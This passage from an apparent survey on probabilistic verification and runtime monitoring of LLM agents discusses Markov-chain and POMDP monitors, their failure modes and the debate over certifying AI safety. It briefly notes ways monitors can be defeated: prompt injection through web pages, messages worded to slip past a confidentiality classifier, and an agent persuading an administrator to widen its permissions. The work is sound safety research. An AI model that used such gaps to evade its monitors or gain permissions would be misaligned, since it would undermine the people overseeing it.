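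Besides enough runs, the theorem requires that the agent's future depend only on the current abstract state. Suppose the agent leaves the kitchen for two equally common errands. It always returns in time from the short one but returns late from the long one half the time. If the abstract state doesn't record which errand the agent is on, the chain assigns both a risk of 1/4. A monitor that tolerates a risk of 0.3 then never stops the long errand, however many runs it has learned from. In POMDP terms, the chain treats an observation as a state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor abstraction.

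The agent's behaviour may change after deployment. Wang and colleagues learn the chain before deployment and do not update it, so it describes an agent that has never received the monitor's warnings. A new version of the language model, or an attacker who writes instructions into a web page, could also make the learned frequencies irrelevant.

One can at least test whether the abstraction is adequate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that groups an agent's steps by features such as the tool used, whether the step was a retry and any error code. It fits a Markov chain to the groups and checks whether a chain in which the next step depends on the last two groups would fit the data better. It also compares the predicted and observed times to success. On data from seven simulated agent systems, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps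 differed from the observed frequency by at most 0.053. TraceToChain has not yet been tested on recordings from real benchmarks. Passing these checks does not show that the chain is right, since an event twenty steps earlier might still affect what the agent does next.

Rare failures are also hard to estimate. TraceToChain, like ProbGuard, adds 1 to each count. If an agent passes through a state 30 times without failing there, and the chain has four ordinary states, the estimated probability of failing from that state is 1/(30 + 6), or about 2.8%. This estimate mostly reflects the added 1, not the agent's behaviour. It would be no use for checking a requirement such as the one suggested in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, that the probability of an agent accessing data without authentication be below 0.01. Supporting that claim directly with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent runs without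 a violation.

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, argues that a proof made before deployment may no longer hold once an agent interacts with the real world. His program therefore updates an MDP while the agent runs and repeatedly checks it with Storm. The example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs, with states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Developers define these states by hand. Koohestani presents the program as a proof of concept and does not measure how accurate its predictions are.

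One of AgentGuard's checks computes the highest probability of a successful fix over all policies in the learned MDP, which can overestimate the agent's actual chance of success. Suppose the agent searches the code 75% of the time, which leads to a fix with probability 0.2, and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time, which leads to a fix with probability 0.6. The agent succeeds with probability 0.3, but the check returns 0.6.

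Simpler models may be enough for some purposes. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes small finite-state machines that record which step can directly follow which. They are built only from successful runs, but a monitor can use them to predict failures and stop a run early. They are useful for spotting unusual behaviour, but do not bound the probability of a failure.

### Guarantees that do not predict the agent

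Another approach is to check each action when the agent proposes it, without modelling how the agent chooses. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, consider an agent that wants to send data to an outside service. The data depend on two earlier messages, which a classifier gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing confidential information. A monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.5 would allow the action. But the probability that at least one message is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if not.

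Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor computes an upper bound that holds however the errors are correlated. The exact calculation is a linear program whose size grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, so they replace it with a smaller optimisation problem whose answer is never too low. On benchmarks with agents that use a command line, the monitor gave a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods. The bound depends on measured error rates for tools such as the classifier. They assume that attackers cannot change these rates, and leave it to others to validate this. The assumption would fail if an attacker could word a message so that the classifier misses it.

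*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) keeps the POMDP but uses a separate program, instead of the language model, to track the hidden state. The program computes the exact belief and gives the language model only that belief, not the history. This improved results on the Tiger problem and a simulated network attack. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combination is a policy for the belief MDP and therefore inherits the optimality guarantees of POMDP theory. The theory guarantees that a good policy of this form exists, not that the language model follows it. For example, an agent that always opens the left door in the Tiger problem is also a policy for the belief MDP. The method also requires a correct POMDP to start with.

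### The dispute over certification

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) for building powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements. AI could find the proofs and a simple program could check them, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a general framework with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification in the model. Probabilistic model checking of a POMDP has the same structure.

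In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argue that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would harm people. With such an algorithm, one could check a program that simulates any chosen computation and does something harmful when the computation halts. The result would show whether the computation halts, which is undecidable in general.

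The argument is valid, but it concerns a checker that must judge every program correctly. Advocates of certification need only a checker that never approves a harmful program, even if it rejects some safe ones. The POMDP results support this reply. No algorithm can find the best policy in every POMDP, but an algorithm can compute the success probability of any given finite-state controller in polynomial time. If designers deploy only controllers they have checked, they never have to solve the undecidable problem.

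This restriction reduces performance, and the undecidability results do not measure by how much. Extracting a controller from the recurrent network reduced performance only slightly on the single drone model, but on the enlarged Avoid model the loss grew as the network improved. It is an open question how much performance a highly capable agent would lose under such a restriction, and the systems in these experiments are far too small to answer it.

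Undecidability matters more when the defender does not choose the policy, because an intruder need not use a finite-state controller that is easy to check. Certifying that no intruder succeeds requires an upper bound on the probability of success over all policies. No general method can always provide one, even when the true probability is far below the required limit. The defender still designs the system, however, and may be able to avoid the undecidable case by imposing a deadline or keeping the number of reachable beliefs finite, though the analysis can still take too long.

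Andrew Dickson raises a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and he argues that the physical world is too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees about what an AI system will do in it, so a proof would at best cover a rough approximation. This objection would hold even if every POMDP question were decidable, and the examples in this section support it more than they support the argument from undecidability. A small error in the sensor's accuracy invalidated a correct proof about the intruder, and the ProbGuard theorem does not cover the case where the abstraction is badly chosen.

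A model that uses probability intervals or a set of POMDPs can include the real system without identifying it, and a guarantee that holds for every POMDP it allows then covers the real system. The guarantee is useful only if the resulting bounds are narrow enough. In the Orchard game, the rules are fully known and only the die is uncertain, yet the intervals leave open whether the players win more often than they lose. For an agent on the open internet, the modeller would also have to be sure that the model omitted no important event, which wider intervals for the listed probabilities would not ensure.

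The case for certification is stronger where engineers build the environment themselves. Suppose a language-model agent works inside a system that controls which files it can read and which messages it can send. The engineers can model this system as a POMDP and leave the agent's choices unrestricted. An upper bound on the probability of a leak then holds for every policy, including one with unlimited memory and one that a more capable future agent might follow, so the engineers don't need a learned model of the agent or any assumption about its intentions. The analysis of the NRL pump likewise let the low-security side use any policy to guess the secret. But the bound covers only the actions in the model. If the agent can also persuade an administrator to change its permissions, the engineers have to model the administrator too.
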